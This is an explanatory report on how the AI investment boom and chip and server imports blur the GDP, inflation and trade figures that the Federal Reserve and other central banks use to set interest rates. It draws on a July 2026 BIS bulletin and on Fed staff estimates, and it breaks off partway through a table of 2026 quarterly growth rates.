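# How AI investment and trade distort the data behind interest-rate decisions, and the BIS warning of July 2026

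## What the BIS economists warned of, and how interest rates depend on data

Central banks raise interest rates when they judge that demand exceeds what the economy can produce, and cut them when demand falls short. They base that judgement largely on official statistics for output, prices and jobs. The boom in spending on data centres, chips and power for artificial intelligence (AI) has grown large enough to move several of those statistics at once, and the movements do not always mean what they would in an ordinary upswing.

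Central banks own the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, which does research and coordination for them. On 28 July 2026, four BIS economists published a short warning, *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026). They argue that AI "blurs the cyclical signals on which central banks rely", meaning the signs economists use to tell a boom from a slump. This raises the risk that central banks set interest rates too low or too high.

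Four BIS staff members, Iñaki Aldasoro, Leonardo Gambacorta, Enisse Kharroubi and Matthias Rottner, wrote the six-page paper, which is number 130 in the BIS Bulletin series. A notice at the front states that the views are theirs and not necessarily those of the BIS or its member central banks. Early news reports tended to overlook this disclaimer. Jones's Reuters article, *BIS says AI boom risks clouding central banks' inflation signals*, attributed the warning to the BIS itself. Axios' *Why AI makes central banking tougher* named the four economists but introduced their paper as the work of "a leading international body".

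The BIS had set out its own view a month earlier in *Progress and peril* (2026), the opening chapter of its annual report. The chapter lists AI as one of several pressures, alongside energy supply, public debt and fragile credit markets, and in it the BIS calls for monetary policy strategies that hold up across a wide range of AI outcomes. The bulletin is compatible with the chapter but narrower, and it puts more weight on how central banks assess the economy.

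### The argument of Bulletin 130

Aldasoro and colleagues begin with demand, the subject of most of their evidence. In the United States, spending on data centres, the equipment in them and factories for IT products has risen to 0.8% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what a country produces in a given period). The Australian figure is above 1%, but the two are only roughly comparable. According to the paper's online annex, the Australian figure covers buildings and equipment across the whole information, media and telecommunications sector, so some of it may have little to do with AI. Industry forecasts show global AI-related investment rising from $500 billion to between $3 trillion and $4 trillion by 2030.

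Trade and share prices add to the effect. Chip prices have risen, so exporters such as Korea and Malaysia earn more for their exports, while countries building data centres pay more for imported equipment. AI firms grew from 24% to 40% of the US stock market's total value between 2022 and 2025, and households tend to spend more when their shares gain value. The BIS economists see this in American consumption and, to a lesser extent, in the euro area.

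The economists are much less sure about AI's effect on supply. AI could raise productivity, which would let an economy produce more without pushing up prices. Studies of single tasks such as coding or customer support often find sizeable gains, but estimates for whole economies vary widely. The median estimate is that AI adds about half a percentage point a year to growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that additional labour and capital do not explain. The economists point out that gains on single tasks may take time to reach the aggregate figures, partly because business first has to shift between firms.

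Spending on data centres raises demand now, while any productivity gain raises supply later, so AI could raise inflation before lowering it, though even that order is uncertain. In standard economic models, households that expect higher incomes spend more before their incomes rise, which adds to inflation. This effect shrinks, and may reverse, if productivity rises faster than people expected or if workers save more because they fear for their jobs.

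If a central bank credits AI with more new capacity than AI has created, or misses part of the extra demand, it will keep rates too low and let inflation build. If it makes the opposite mistake, it will keep rates too high and hold back growth the economy could have sustained. The BIS economists call either error "policy miscalibration". They do not estimate how large such an error might be or say which they consider more likely.

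The BIS paper offers only one sentence of policy advice, that a "gradual and data-dependent approach" may reduce the risk of error, so Jones was nearly right to report that the BIS stopped short of recommendations. Gradual moves make sense because a small step in the wrong direction does less harm and is easier to reverse. Dependence on data is harder to reconcile with the rest of the argument. Waiting for more data helps if later figures will be clearer, as they may be once productivity gains have had time to appear. It helps much less if economists cannot separate demand from supply in the figures at all, and waiting has drawbacks of its own when inflation is already above target.

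### From statistics to an interest rate

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, sets a target range for the rate at which banks lend to one another overnight, and other borrowing costs tend to follow that rate. When borrowing costs rise, firms invest less and households buy less on credit, so demand weakens and prices rise more slowly. This often takes a year or more, so a central bank has to judge where inflation is heading rather than just react to last month's figure. To do that, it needs to know how close the economy is to the limit of what it can produce.

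The decision therefore depends mainly on how far inflation is from its target, which is 2% in the United States, and how much spare capacity, or slack, the economy has. Formal rules combine these two measures in an equation. The Federal Reserve consults several such rules but does not bind itself to any of them, according to *Monetary Policy* (2026), part of its July report to Congress.

The right response also depends on what caused the inflation. If demand has outrun capacity, a higher interest rate helps by reducing demand. If a war has interrupted the supply of oil, a higher rate does not restore that supply, and the BIS considers it reasonable to accept a one-off rise in prices, provided people do not start to expect further rises.

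The terms that recur in these decisions fall into two groups. Statistical agencies measure some of them. Economists have to infer the others.

| Term | Meaning | Measured or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Real GDP | The volume of goods and services that a country produces, with price changes taken out | Measured |
| Consumer price index (CPI) | The prices that US urban households pay out of pocket | Measured |
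| Personal consumption expenditures (PCE) price index | A broader measure of US consumer prices, in which the Fed states its 2% target | Measured |
| Core inflation | Inflation in either index, leaving out food and energy | Measured |
| Potential output | The output that an economy can sustain without pushing inflation up | Inferred |
| Output gap | Actual output minus potential output, as a percentage of potential | Inferred |
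| Natural rate of interest (r*) | The real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy | Inferred |
| Natural rate of unemployment (u*) | The unemployment rate consistent with stable inflation | Inferred |

To calculate the CPI, staff of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) collect prices in 75 urban areas, from about 22,000 shops and other businesses and 6,000 housing units. The BLS's *Consumer Price Index* (2026), its release for June, gives a margin of error. When the reported monthly rise is 0.2%, the true figure very probably lies between 0.12% and 0.28%. That margin covers the error from collecting only a sample of prices, but not any error from tracking the wrong product.

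The PCE index is broader. *Personal Consumption Expenditures Price Index* (2026), from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts, defines it as covering what people living in the country pay and what others pay on their behalf, such as medical care paid for by an employer's insurance. The Fed gives particular attention to core PCE inflation because it has predicted future overall inflation better than the overall rate has.

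Potential output cannot be measured directly, so economists estimate it from the past behaviour of output, employment and inflation. A modest change in the estimate can reverse the policy conclusion. Suppose actual output is 102 and potential output is 100. The output gap is plus 2%, which supports a higher interest rate. But if AI has raised potential output to 103, the same published GDP figure implies a gap of about minus 1%, which supports a lower rate.

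In the rules it consults, the Fed replaces the output gap with an unemployment gap, the difference between the actual unemployment rate and an estimate of u*, because its legal mandate refers to employment. Like potential output, u* can't be observed directly, so whether June 2026's unemployment rate of 4.2% meant a tight labour market depended on the estimate used.

Whether an interest rate stimulates or restrains the economy depends on the natural rate of interest, r*. In late July 2026 the Fed's target range was 3.5% to 3.75%, and the latest core PCE inflation rate was 3.4%, so the real interest rate was roughly 0.2%. That would be close to neutral if r* were zero, but if r* were 1%, the Fed would be stimulating an economy whose inflation was already too high. Aldasoro and colleagues warn that the AI boom may be shifting both r* and u*, the natural rate of unemployment. The Fed writes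 that these benchmarks can be estimated only "with considerable uncertainty".

### Three different problems with the data

The BIS economists describe blurred signals and moving benchmarks, but they don't claim that official figures are wrong. Their closest remark to a complaint about measurement is that productivity gains are "uneven and hard to measure". The evidence that particular US figures are inaccurate comes from other economists, some of them at the Fed. These possible faults are best considered separately because they call for different remedies.

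Some numbers are mismeasured. *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation* (Barbarino, Diercks and Miran, 2026) points out that US statisticians adjust household spending on software for inflation with a price index that includes flash drives, although the spending category contains none. When demand from data centres drove up the price of memory chips, software looked more expensive than it was, an error that a better index would correct.

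Other numbers are correct but easily misread. Real GDP measures volumes, so when the price of chips rises, a chip-exporting country's income grows faster than its real GDP. An analyst who judges the country's spending power by real GDP alone will underestimate it, so the analyst also needs a figure for income.

Some figures are accurate and correctly interpreted but still cannot show whether demand or supply has changed. Strong growth during a wave of data-centre construction may reflect a temporary surge in spending or a lasting rise in what the economy can produce. Neither a new index nor a companion statistic can fully settle which it is. Evidence from prices, wages and productivity can narrow the possibilities, and the answer may become clear with time.

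Most of Bulletin 130 is about this inability to separate demand from supply. It also finds a gap between income and output in exporting countries, but it barely discusses mismeasurement. A single statistic can have several of these problems at once. For example, a corrected software price index would still not show whether prices rose because customers wanted more software or because it cost more to supply.

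### The week of publication

The bulletin appeared when central banks were facing an oil shock and high inflation. War with Iran had broken out in late February 2026 and effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz. According to the BIS, the closure cut crude oil flows by more than 10 million barrels a day, about 13% of normal world supply. By May, US consumer energy prices were 24% higher than a year before. PCE inflation had reached 4.1%, and core PCE inflation 3.4%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Recent Economic and Financial Developments* (2026).

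Even without AI, it was hard to tell how much of this would last. Core CPI inflation in the same month was 2.9%. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas's "trimmed" measure of PCE inflation, designed to reduce the influence of unusual price movements, was 2.4%, slightly lower than a year earlier. Underlying inflation was therefore well above target or fairly close to it, depending on the measure.

AI had already affected these figures. The Fed linked part of the rise in core goods prices to software, computers and other electronics, and thought data centres' demand for chips and components was the likely cause. AI was also supporting economic activity while high energy prices slowed it. Aldasoro and colleagues describe the boom as a powerful counterweight to the energy shock, so growth figures for 2026 combine the two effects.

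The bulletin came out on 28 July, the day before the Federal Reserve (2026) announced that it would leave its rate unchanged, over three dissenting votes for an increase. The Bank of England and the Bank of Japan met on 30 July. By November, some Fed policymakers were suggesting a half-point rise for December, according to Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026).

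The committee decided the day before the newest reading of its preferred inflation index came out. The BEA's *Personal Income and Outlays, June 2026* (2026), published the next morning, put PCE inflation at 3.7% and the core rate at 3.3%. The latest output data in the Federal Reserve's *Summary* (2026) of its July report covered the first quarter, when capital investment rose considerably and household consumption only very modestly. Any judgement of the American economy's strength therefore depended heavily on what that investment consisted of and how much of it counted as American output.

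## How AI investment is counted in GDP

The BEA works out American GDP mainly by adding up what households, firms and governments spend on finished goods and services. The total has to match what the country produced, so the sum includes exports and ends with a subtraction:

GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports

Investment here means buildings, equipment, software and research, plus any change in firms' inventories. Exports are added because they were made in the United States, even though foreigners bought them. Imports are subtracted because the other items already include them. When an American buys a laptop made in Vietnam, its price is counted in consumption, so subtracting the same amount as an import leaves GDP unchanged.

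Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data centre. American builders, electricians and suppliers earn $40 million of that, and the other $60 million pays for imported servers. Investment rises by $100 million, and so do final sales to private domestic purchasers, a common gauge of private demand that adds consumer spending and private fixed investment. GDP rises by only $40 million. The project's import content, the share produced abroad, is 60%.

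Only part of the $100 million is American production, but the imported servers did not make GDP smaller. The "drag" from AI imports only removes the amount those imports added to investment. Under its chart of growth contributions for late 2025, BEA (2026) explains that a fall in imports "results in a positive contribution to GDP". This is true as arithmetic, but if the company had cancelled the servers, investment would also have been $60 million lower, and GDP would have been the same.

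### The categories that stand in for AI

The national accounts have no line for AI, so economists have to use existing categories, all of which also include things unrelated to AI. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a July 2026 note by three Federal Reserve Board staff economists (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), sets out the options. It uses the first four categories below and leaves out communication equipment, because so much of it has nothing to do with data centres. Other economists use the broader headings in the last two rows.

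| Category | AI spending in it | Other spending in it |
|---|---|---|
| Computers and peripheral equipment | Servers, including the AI chips inside them | Office computers |
| Software | Software for AI | All other business software |
| Data-centre construction | The buildings | Data centres for ordinary cloud services |
| Power facilities | Electrical work for data centres | Power for factories and utilities |
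| Communication equipment | Networks inside data centres | Mobile phones, broadcasting equipment |
| Information processing equipment | Computers and communication equipment together | Medical instruments, photocopiers |
| Research and development | Chip design, training of AI models | All other research |

Data-centre construction is the category most clearly tied to AI, but the building is a small part of a data centre's cost. Most of the money goes on the computers inside, and the official figures for computers mix AI servers with office machines.

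Company accounts offer another way to measure AI investment, since a handful of technology firms do most of the spending. Amazon is consistently the largest spender, but Soto and colleagues point out that servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of the value of its property and equipment at the end of 2025. Much of the rest serves its delivery business. Company totals also include data centres in other countries and miss some leased capacity.

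A third method, used by the research group Epoch AI, projects the 2015–2022 trend in computers' share of GDP forward and attributes everything above it to AI. This excludes ordinary office computers without requiring a separate count of them. The method becomes less reliable over time because the AI figure also includes the effects of other changes since 2022.

The BIS economists face the same difficulty in several countries. Alongside their figure of 0.8% of GDP for the United States, they plot a much broader US series that also includes software and other IT equipment. The *Online annex* by Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues describes the euro-area series as computer hardware, telecommunications equipment, software and databases. The Chinese series combines investment by IT service firms and electronics manufacturers. Because these definitions differ so much, the series cannot show which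 country spends most on AI relative to its size. The Australian figure of over 1% cannot be used for that comparison either.

All these figures measure gross spending, including imports. They are also levels, so they do not show how much a category adds to growth. If spending equal to 0.8% of GDP grew by half in a year, it would add about 0.4 percentage points to growth before subtracting imports, but it would add very little if it only kept pace with GDP.

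### How a small category can dominate growth

A category's contribution to GDP growth is roughly its share of GDP multiplied by its own growth rate. Information processing equipment and software made up about 4% of American GDP in early 2025. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), reports that this category grew at an annual rate of 36% in the first quarter of that year. It therefore contributed about 1.4 percentage points to GDP growth, while the economy as a whole shrank at an annual rate of 0.6%, according to the BEA's figures at the time.

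Soto and colleagues use a more exact version of the same calculation. They multiply the category's share of GDP in the previous quarter by the growth in its volume during the quarter, then multiply by four to get an annual rate. They then add a correction, because official annual rates compound quarterly growth instead of multiplying it by four. For a category of this size in an ordinary quarter, the correction is less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

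Contributions in percentage points are easier to compare than shares of growth, which also depend on how the rest of the economy did. A contribution of one percentage point is a quarter of growth when GDP rises by 4% and all of it when GDP rises by 1%. If other categories shrink, a single category can account for more than 100% of growth.

### Estimates from almost nothing to nearly all

The best-known high estimate comes from Jason Furman, a Harvard economist. He calculated that information processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American GDP growth in the first half of 2025, and that excluding them, GDP grew at an annual rate of just 0.1%, as Fortune (2025) reported. Furman cautioned that his calculation does not estimate what would have happened without the boom.

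Furman's 92% figure divides tech investment, including imports, by GDP growth, which excludes them. Total growth was also very weak in early 2025, which made any contribution to it look large. At the time, BEA figures showed a decline of 0.6% in the first quarter and growth of 3.8% in the second. The BEA has since revised these figures, and a chart in Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, shows them as 0.1% and 4%. If tech investment contributed as much as Furman estimated, its share of the revised growth would be a little over 70%.

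At the other extreme, Goldman Sachs described the contribution of AI investment to American growth in 2025 as "basically zero", because imports offset so much of the spending. One official series lends this some support. The BEA calculates the contribution of "final sales of computers", which are purchases of computers by all final buyers minus net imports. BEA's *Contributions to percent change in real gross domestic product* (2026) lists this contribution as 0.28 percentage points for the second quarter of 2025, 0.35 for the third and minus 0.31 for the fourth, an average of about 0.1. But the series leaves out software and construction, where more of the work is American.

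Carpinelli and colleagues keep Furman's two categories but subtract imports of technology products. This lowers the categories' contribution to growth in the first quarter of 2025 from over 1 percentage point to about 0.3. The net contributions for the second and third quarters are 0.6 and 0.2 points. They put the average at around 20% of growth over the nine months, although their rounded quarterly figures imply closer to 15%. Consumers contributed much more in the second and third quarters, at 1.7 and 2.4 points.

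Other work on 2025 mostly fits this pattern. The investment bank Evercore ISI, cited by Carpinelli and colleagues, found that AI's share of growth in the first half of the year was 70% before subtracting imports and similar to their result afterwards. Allen, of the consultancy Pantheon Macroeconomics, told Fortune (2026) that AI-related sectors supplied 0.3 percentage points of the 2.5% average growth in the first three quarters. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Patro and Rubinton, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, uses a wide set of investment categories that includes research and development, and concludes that they "contributed significantly" over the same nine months. Press reports also gave a share of about 40% for 2025, for example The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI giving you dot-com déjà vu?* (2026).

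By 2026 the net contribution had grown. Knightley's *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, an analysis for the bank ING, compares the second quarter of 2026 with the same quarter a year earlier, which smooths out the jumps between quarters. Tech investment accounts for 50% of growth when it includes all information processing equipment, software and data-centre construction. Counting only computers as equipment lowers the share to 44%, and subtracting net imports of computers and chips lowers it to 36%. Knightley settles on about a third, because some of the spending would have gone on ordinary technology anyway.

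| Estimate | Period | Imports subtracted? | AI or tech contribution to growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | First half of 2025 | No | 92% of growth |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First quarter of 2025 | No | Over 1 percentage point |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First quarter of 2025 | Yes | About 0.3 points |
| Goldman Sachs | 2025 | Yes | "Basically zero" |
| Soto and colleagues | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Partly | 0.14 points |
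| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | Partly | 0.73 points |
| Knightley | Year to second quarter of 2026 | No | 44–50% of growth |
| Knightley | Year to second quarter of 2026 | Yes | 36% of growth |

Most of the disagreement therefore comes from differences in definitions and dates. The net estimates are the right ones for judging how much AI investment adds to American production. The two most detailed net estimates for the first nine months of 2025 are close, at 0.3 points and just under 0.4. The gross estimates measure how much American firms are spending.

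### The Federal Reserve staff estimate

Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports the quarterly results from the Federal Reserve note. In the last quarter of 2025, AI-related spending contributed about 0.75 percentage points to GDP growth before imports. Net imports of computers, peripherals and parts subtracted 0.61 points, leaving 0.14. In the first quarter of 2026, AI-related spending contributed 0.73 points of the 2.1% total growth after imports. Net imports had subtracted 0.45 points, so the contribution before imports was close to 1.2.

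Between these two quarters, gross spending's contribution to growth rose by about half, while the net contribution rose fivefold. An economist who looked only at the fourth quarter could easily have thought the boom had faded. Total US imports would not have corrected that impression, because they fell that quarter even though computer imports rose.

The "partly" in the table refers to an adjustment that makes the result less certain. The accounts do not separate computers imported for firms from those imported for households. A student's laptop is not AI investment, so subtracting all computer imports would remove too much. Soto and colleagues therefore count only a fraction of the trade in computers. For imports, the fraction is imports of capital goods, such as machinery, divided by imports of capital and consumer goods together. They calculate a separate fraction for exports in the same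 way.

The fraction describes trade in general, but data centres buy servers in bulk. If firms take a larger share of imported computers than of other imported goods, which seems likely at present, the method subtracts too little and overstates AI's contribution. If the fraction were 0.6, for example, counting all the computer trade would raise the subtraction for early 2026 from 0.45 to 0.75 points and cut AI's net contribution from 0.73 to 0.43 points.

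The three economists list several limits of their approach. There is no agreed way to identify AI investment in the accounts. Power facilities include electrical work for customers unrelated to AI, while leaving out communication equipment omits some AI spending. The method subtracts only imported computers and their parts, so imported cooling and electrical equipment stays in the total. Most of these choices push the estimate up.

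BEA also raised its estimate of total GDP growth for the first quarter of 2026 from 2.1% to 2.5% in September, according to its *GDP Price Index* (2026), a page that records its GDP announcements. AI spending's contribution of 0.73 points was 35% of the old figure and, assuming the revision did not change that contribution, is 29% of the new one.

### Growth without the boom

These sums split recorded growth into parts and treat each part as independent. But data centres compete with other projects for workers, equipment and credit, so the sums don't show how fast the economy would have grown without AI. Business investment outside technology fell year on year for six consecutive quarters, from late 2024 to early 2026, and Knightley suspects that tech spending displaced some of it. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) cites reports that firms in several parts of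 the country cannot find construction workers. If the workers building data centres would otherwise have built offices or houses, the boom added less to GDP than its share of growth implies.

S&P Global roughly estimated how large GDP would have been in the second quarter of 2025 without the AI boom. It assumed that spending on data centres, power construction, information processing equipment, software and research would have grown in line with its 2011–2022 trend, and found that actual GDP was about half a percentage point larger. That difference reflects several years of extra spending, so it is not comparable with a growth rate for a single quarter. The estimate also assumes that other investment would have been the same.

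Estimates based on investment leave out the services that data centres sell once they open, which also contribute to GDP. A household's chatbot subscription counts as consumption. A foreign firm that rents computing power from an American data centre adds to exports, and a laboratory that rents it to train a model adds to investment, because the accounts count research as investment. But when a car manufacturer pays for AI, the payment is an intermediate input, a cost of making cars. It adds nothing to GDP directly, and GDP rises only if the firm uses the AI to produce more or better cars.

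Carpinelli and colleagues expect yearly sales from new data centres to be of the same order as the investment in them. They base this on a rack of 72 advanced AI chips, which costs about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the building and cooling. Cloud companies charged between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year for an equivalent rack, with running costs of around $0.2 million, so a fully rented rack would pay for itself in about a year. The estimate depends on rental prices staying high, racks staying full and most customers being final users, though they had no direct data on how many customers are final users.

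GDP can also be calculated from production, by adding up the value added of each industry, which is its sales minus the inputs it buys from others. This method needs no separate correction for imports, and it covers AI services as well as chips and software. Using it, Carpinelli and colleagues find that technology industries added 0.5 points to growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second, about 40% of growth in the half-year. Their net investment figures are lower, at 0.3 and 0.6. The production figures probably overstate AI's contribution, because these industries also do a lot of ordinary IT work.

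### What the accounts may miss

So far the problem has been how to interpret correct figures. Carpinelli and colleagues say the figures themselves might also understate AI. They name several ways this could happen but do not estimate the size of any of them.

Statisticians might mistakenly record servers as intermediate inputs instead of investment. In the example of the $100 million data centre, investment would then rise by only the $40 million of local work, but the accounts would still subtract the $60 million of imports shown in customs data. The project would appear to reduce GDP by $20 million, even though Americans had produced $40 million worth of goods and services. Carpinelli and colleagues think this kind of mistake is possible because confidential long-term contracts make AI servers hard to tell apart from other imported equipment.

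Price measurement is another weak point. The BEA calculates the volume of investment by dividing spending by a price index, called a deflator. AI chips improve so quickly that a newer chip can cost more but be cheaper per unit of computing power. Soto and colleagues show that this unit cost has fallen steeply for leading AI chips. Yet according to Baker, prices for computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026, after a period of decline. Some of that increase reflects a real shortage of chips. Any part that reflects better machines makes the deflator too high and the measured volume of investment too low.

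If the deflator misses $5 million of improvement in imported servers, investment and imports are both $5 million too low, and the two errors cancel in GDP. They do not cancel if the BEA uses different price indexes for the same machines as investment and as imports, or if the equipment is American-made, because then there is no import error to offset the one in investment. Whether or not the errors cancel in GDP, the investment figure is still wrong, and so is the estimate of how much computing capacity American firms own.

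The last gap concerns profits from chip design. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, is American, but factories in Asia make its chips, and much of the assembly into servers also takes place abroad. Part of the price of an imported server therefore pays for American design. Suppose design accounts for $20 million of the $60 million in the example. If the accounts record that sum as an export of services, the data centre adds $60 million to GDP ($100 million of investment plus $20 million of exports minus $60 million of imports). If they miss it, the data centre adds only $40 million, and the American design work is counted as foreign.

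The BEA also adds up the incomes people and firms earn from production, which provides a partial check because the total should in principle equal GDP. If spending data were missing a growing amount of American profit that the income data captured, incomes should be growing faster than GDP. In the third quarter of 2026, incomes grew 4.4% and GDP grew 4.3%, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). There is therefore no sign of a large new gap in that quarter, although the check would fail if both sets of data missed the same profits.

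### The figures for late 2026

Private domestic demand has grown faster than output. In the third quarter of 2026, GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% and final sales to private domestic purchasers grew at 5.8%, according to BEA's latest GDP release, from 25 November 2026. The gap was wider in the second quarter, when GDP grew by 2.2% and these sales by 4.6%, according to BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026).

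AI spending was one reason for the strong demand. In the first estimate for the third quarter, investment in information processing equipment grew at a rate of 37.4% and investment in software at 9.6% (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) gave the same 37.4% figure for a narrower category, computers and related equipment. It also reported that a surge in imports of AI-related goods had held GDP back.

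A central bank that looked only at final sales would overestimate the pressure on the American economy, because factories in Asia and Mexico meet part of the demand they measure without using American workers or capacity. GDP is a better guide to that pressure, though final sales better show how willing Americans are to spend. AI doesn't explain the whole gap between the two measures. Final sales also leave out government purchases, exports and changes in inventories, and the imports subtracted in GDP include everything Americans buy from abroad, not just AI equipment.

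Revisions add to the difficulty. The BEA first put third-quarter growth at 3.4% and raised it by 0.9 points within a month, partly because business investment in AI and software turned out stronger, as Brown reported. It had already raised the second-quarter figure from 1.5% to 2.2%. Each revision is about as large as the entire contribution Soto and colleagues attribute to AI in early 2026. *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) cites fourth-quarter forecasts of 2.9% for both GDP and final sales, which would mean slower growth and no gap between the two measures.

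## What chip and server imports do to trade and growth figures

Since early 2024, American imports of goods used to build and run data centres have soared, while imports of everything else have barely grown. Michael Waugh, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, measured the difference in *Trade in AI-Related Products* (2026). According to Axios' *The AI boom's hidden cost* (2026), he was led to AI by a question that the bank's president, Neel Kashkari, kept raising with colleagues, which was why trade with Mexico had not fallen despite new tariffs.

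### Sorting 18,364 products

US trade statistics give every product a ten-digit code. The codes describe the product and not its buyer, so they do not distinguish a cooling system for a data centre from one for an office block. Waugh used a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to compare 18,364 codes with information about the industries they relate to. The model then rated each code's relevance to AI as high, medium or low (Horwich, 2026, *Much more than microchips*). It rated 645 codes as high.

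Computing hardware makes up about half of the trade under those 645 codes. The other half is electrical equipment, networking gear, cooling systems and specialised materials. This half includes refined copper, whose import value has risen by 150% since 2023. Waugh argues that a list limited to semiconductors would miss such products. But copper also goes into houses and power lines, and the method counts all imports under a high-rated code, whatever share data centres buy.

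Waugh got similar results with differently worded instructions and with a cruder matching method that used no language model, which suggests that the results do not depend on one choice of wording. He also had the model explain each decision in writing, which makes mistakes easier to find. These checks cannot show how much of the copper went into data centres, because the codes do not record that.

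### How much AI-related imports grew

AI-related products rose from 15% of US imports in 2023 to 23% in 2025. Their value grew by 72.6% over those two years, while imports with low AI relevance grew by 2.5%.

In January 2026, AI-related imports were 111% above their monthly average for 2023, while imports in the low-relevance group were 14% below theirs. A passage by Waugh, quoted on the economics blog Conversable Economist (2026), dates the 73% rise to January 2026, but Horwich makes clear that it covers the whole of 2025. The full-year figure is the safer measure of the boom because a few large shipments can distort a single month. Still, AI-related imports in January were about 22% above their monthly average for 2025, which suggests that they were still climbing.

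Horwich puts AI-related imports at $379 billion in 2025, but that appears to be the 2023 figure. If imports had grown from $379 billion by 2.5% instead of 72.6%, they would have ended up $265 billion lower. That matches the $265 billion of AI imports in Waugh's deficit calculation, as reported in *The AI boom is single-handedly carrying the U.S. import market* (Bove, 2026). With $379 billion as the 2023 figure, the 2025 total would be about $654 billion.

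These figures are dollar values, and Waugh does not separate prices from quantities, so some of the increase reflects higher chip prices. Real GDP subtracts the volume of imports, so the 73% does not measure how much that subtraction grew.

The mix of goods behind the increase in AI-related imports also affects estimates of AI's contribution to GDP. In their Federal Reserve staff estimate, Soto and colleagues subtract only imported computers and their parts. According to Waugh, imports of computing hardware have at least doubled since 2023 and make up about half of AI-related imports, which implies that they account for roughly 60% or more of the increase. The staff estimate may therefore leave out as much as 40% of that increase by value.

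### Lighter tariffs on AI goods

By the end of 2025, AI-related goods faced an effective tariff of 4.5%, against 12.1% for other goods. The gap widened after April 2025, when the Trump administration announced broad tariffs but exempted electronics and other key AI inputs. About 69% of AI-related imports by value were on at least one list of exemptions, and the most important exemption covers consumer electronics.

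In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down many of the tariffs. The administration reinstated some of them on a different legal basis but kept most AI-related products exempt. A separate presidential proclamation on advanced AI chips also contains broad exceptions for chips used in the United States, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

The two groups of imports began to diverge a year before the new tariffs, so they cannot have caused the split. The tariffs probably widened the gap later by holding back other imports.

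### The deficit without the boom

The US goods deficit (imports of goods minus exports) reached a record $1.2 trillion in 2025. Waugh calculated that if trade in AI-related products had grown since 2023 only as fast as other trade, imports would have been $265 billion lower and exports $71 billion lower, making the deficit $194 billion, or 16%, smaller.

Waugh calls this "a simple accounting exercise", and it rests on two strong assumptions. One is that without the boom, imports of AI-related goods would have grown at the same rate as other imports. But other goods faced much higher tariffs, so AI-related imports might well have grown faster anyway. Assuming growth of 10% instead of 2.5% lowers the estimate of extra imports only modestly, from $265 billion to about $237 billion.

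The other assumption, that nothing else would have changed, is harder to defend. A country runs a trade deficit when it spends more than it produces. If technology companies had not bought servers, they might have paid the money to shareholders, who would have spent some of it on imported cars and clothes. The builders and electricians who work on data centres might have produced something else, perhaps for export. The $194 billion is therefore a good measure of how much AI-related trade contributed to the recorded deficit, but it doesn't reliably predict how much the deficit would shrink if the boom ended.

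### Goods that cross the Mexican border more than once

Mexico and Taiwan each supply about a quarter of America's AI-related imports. Taiwan's share is mostly chips and other computing hardware, while Mexico sells computers as well as electrical, cooling and networking equipment. Mainland China supplies less than 10%.

Imports from Mexico rose by more than 6% in 2025 while imports from Canada fell, although both countries faced the same tariff treatment. Waugh attributes much of the difference to AI-related goods.

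Mexico also buys many of America's AI-related exports, which were 35% higher in 2025 than in 2023. Waugh believes that some of this trade consists of the same parts crossing the border several times. Trade statistics record the full value of a product at each crossing, including work that they have already counted. Here is an invented example, in thousands of dollars:

| Step | US exports | US imports |
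|---|---|---|
| An American plant sells chips to Mexico | 30 | |
| A Mexican plant mounts them on boards and sells these back | | 50 |
| An American plant adds parts and sells the result to Mexico | 70 | |
| A Mexican plant finishes the server and sells it to a US data centre | | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 150 |

The data centre bought one server for $100,000, but the United States recorded $150,000 of imports and $100,000 of exports. Half of the server's value is American work and half is Mexican, so the net import figure of $50,000 is correct. GDP is also correct, because $100,000 of investment plus $100,000 of exports minus $150,000 of imports equals the $50,000 of American work.

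Waugh's deficit estimate largely avoids this problem because it subtracts exports from imports. The problem does affect the 23% share of imports, and it also affects the 73% growth rate if parts now cross the border more often than they did in 2023. Figures for individual countries can also understate how much the boom depends on Taiwan, because US statistics may record a whole server as a Mexican product when a Mexican factory builds it with Taiwanese chips.

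### Quarterly growth in 2025 and 2026

Imports can move quarterly GDP figures sharply even when Americans' spending changes little. The clearest recent case had more to do with tariffs than with AI. In early 2025, American firms rushed to import goods before tariffs rose, then cut back. GDP shrank slightly in the first quarter and rebounded in the second, mainly because imports fell and consumers spent more, according to Floor Daily's *Q2 GDP Revised Up to 3.8% in Third Estimate* (2025).

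Final sales to private domestic purchasers, which leave out trade and inventories, were much steadier. They grew by 1.9%, 2.9%, 2.9% and 1.9% in the four quarters of 2025, according to the St. Louis Fed's FRED series *Real final sales to private domestic purchasers* (2026). Treasury & Risk (2026) noted that economists paid closer attention to this measure in 2025 because swings in trade and inventories had distorted GDP.

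The pattern in 2026 was different. The table shows annual growth rates from BEA releases:

| Quarter of 2026 | GDP | Final sales to private domestic purchasers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (June estimate) | 2.1% | 1.7% | −0.4 points |
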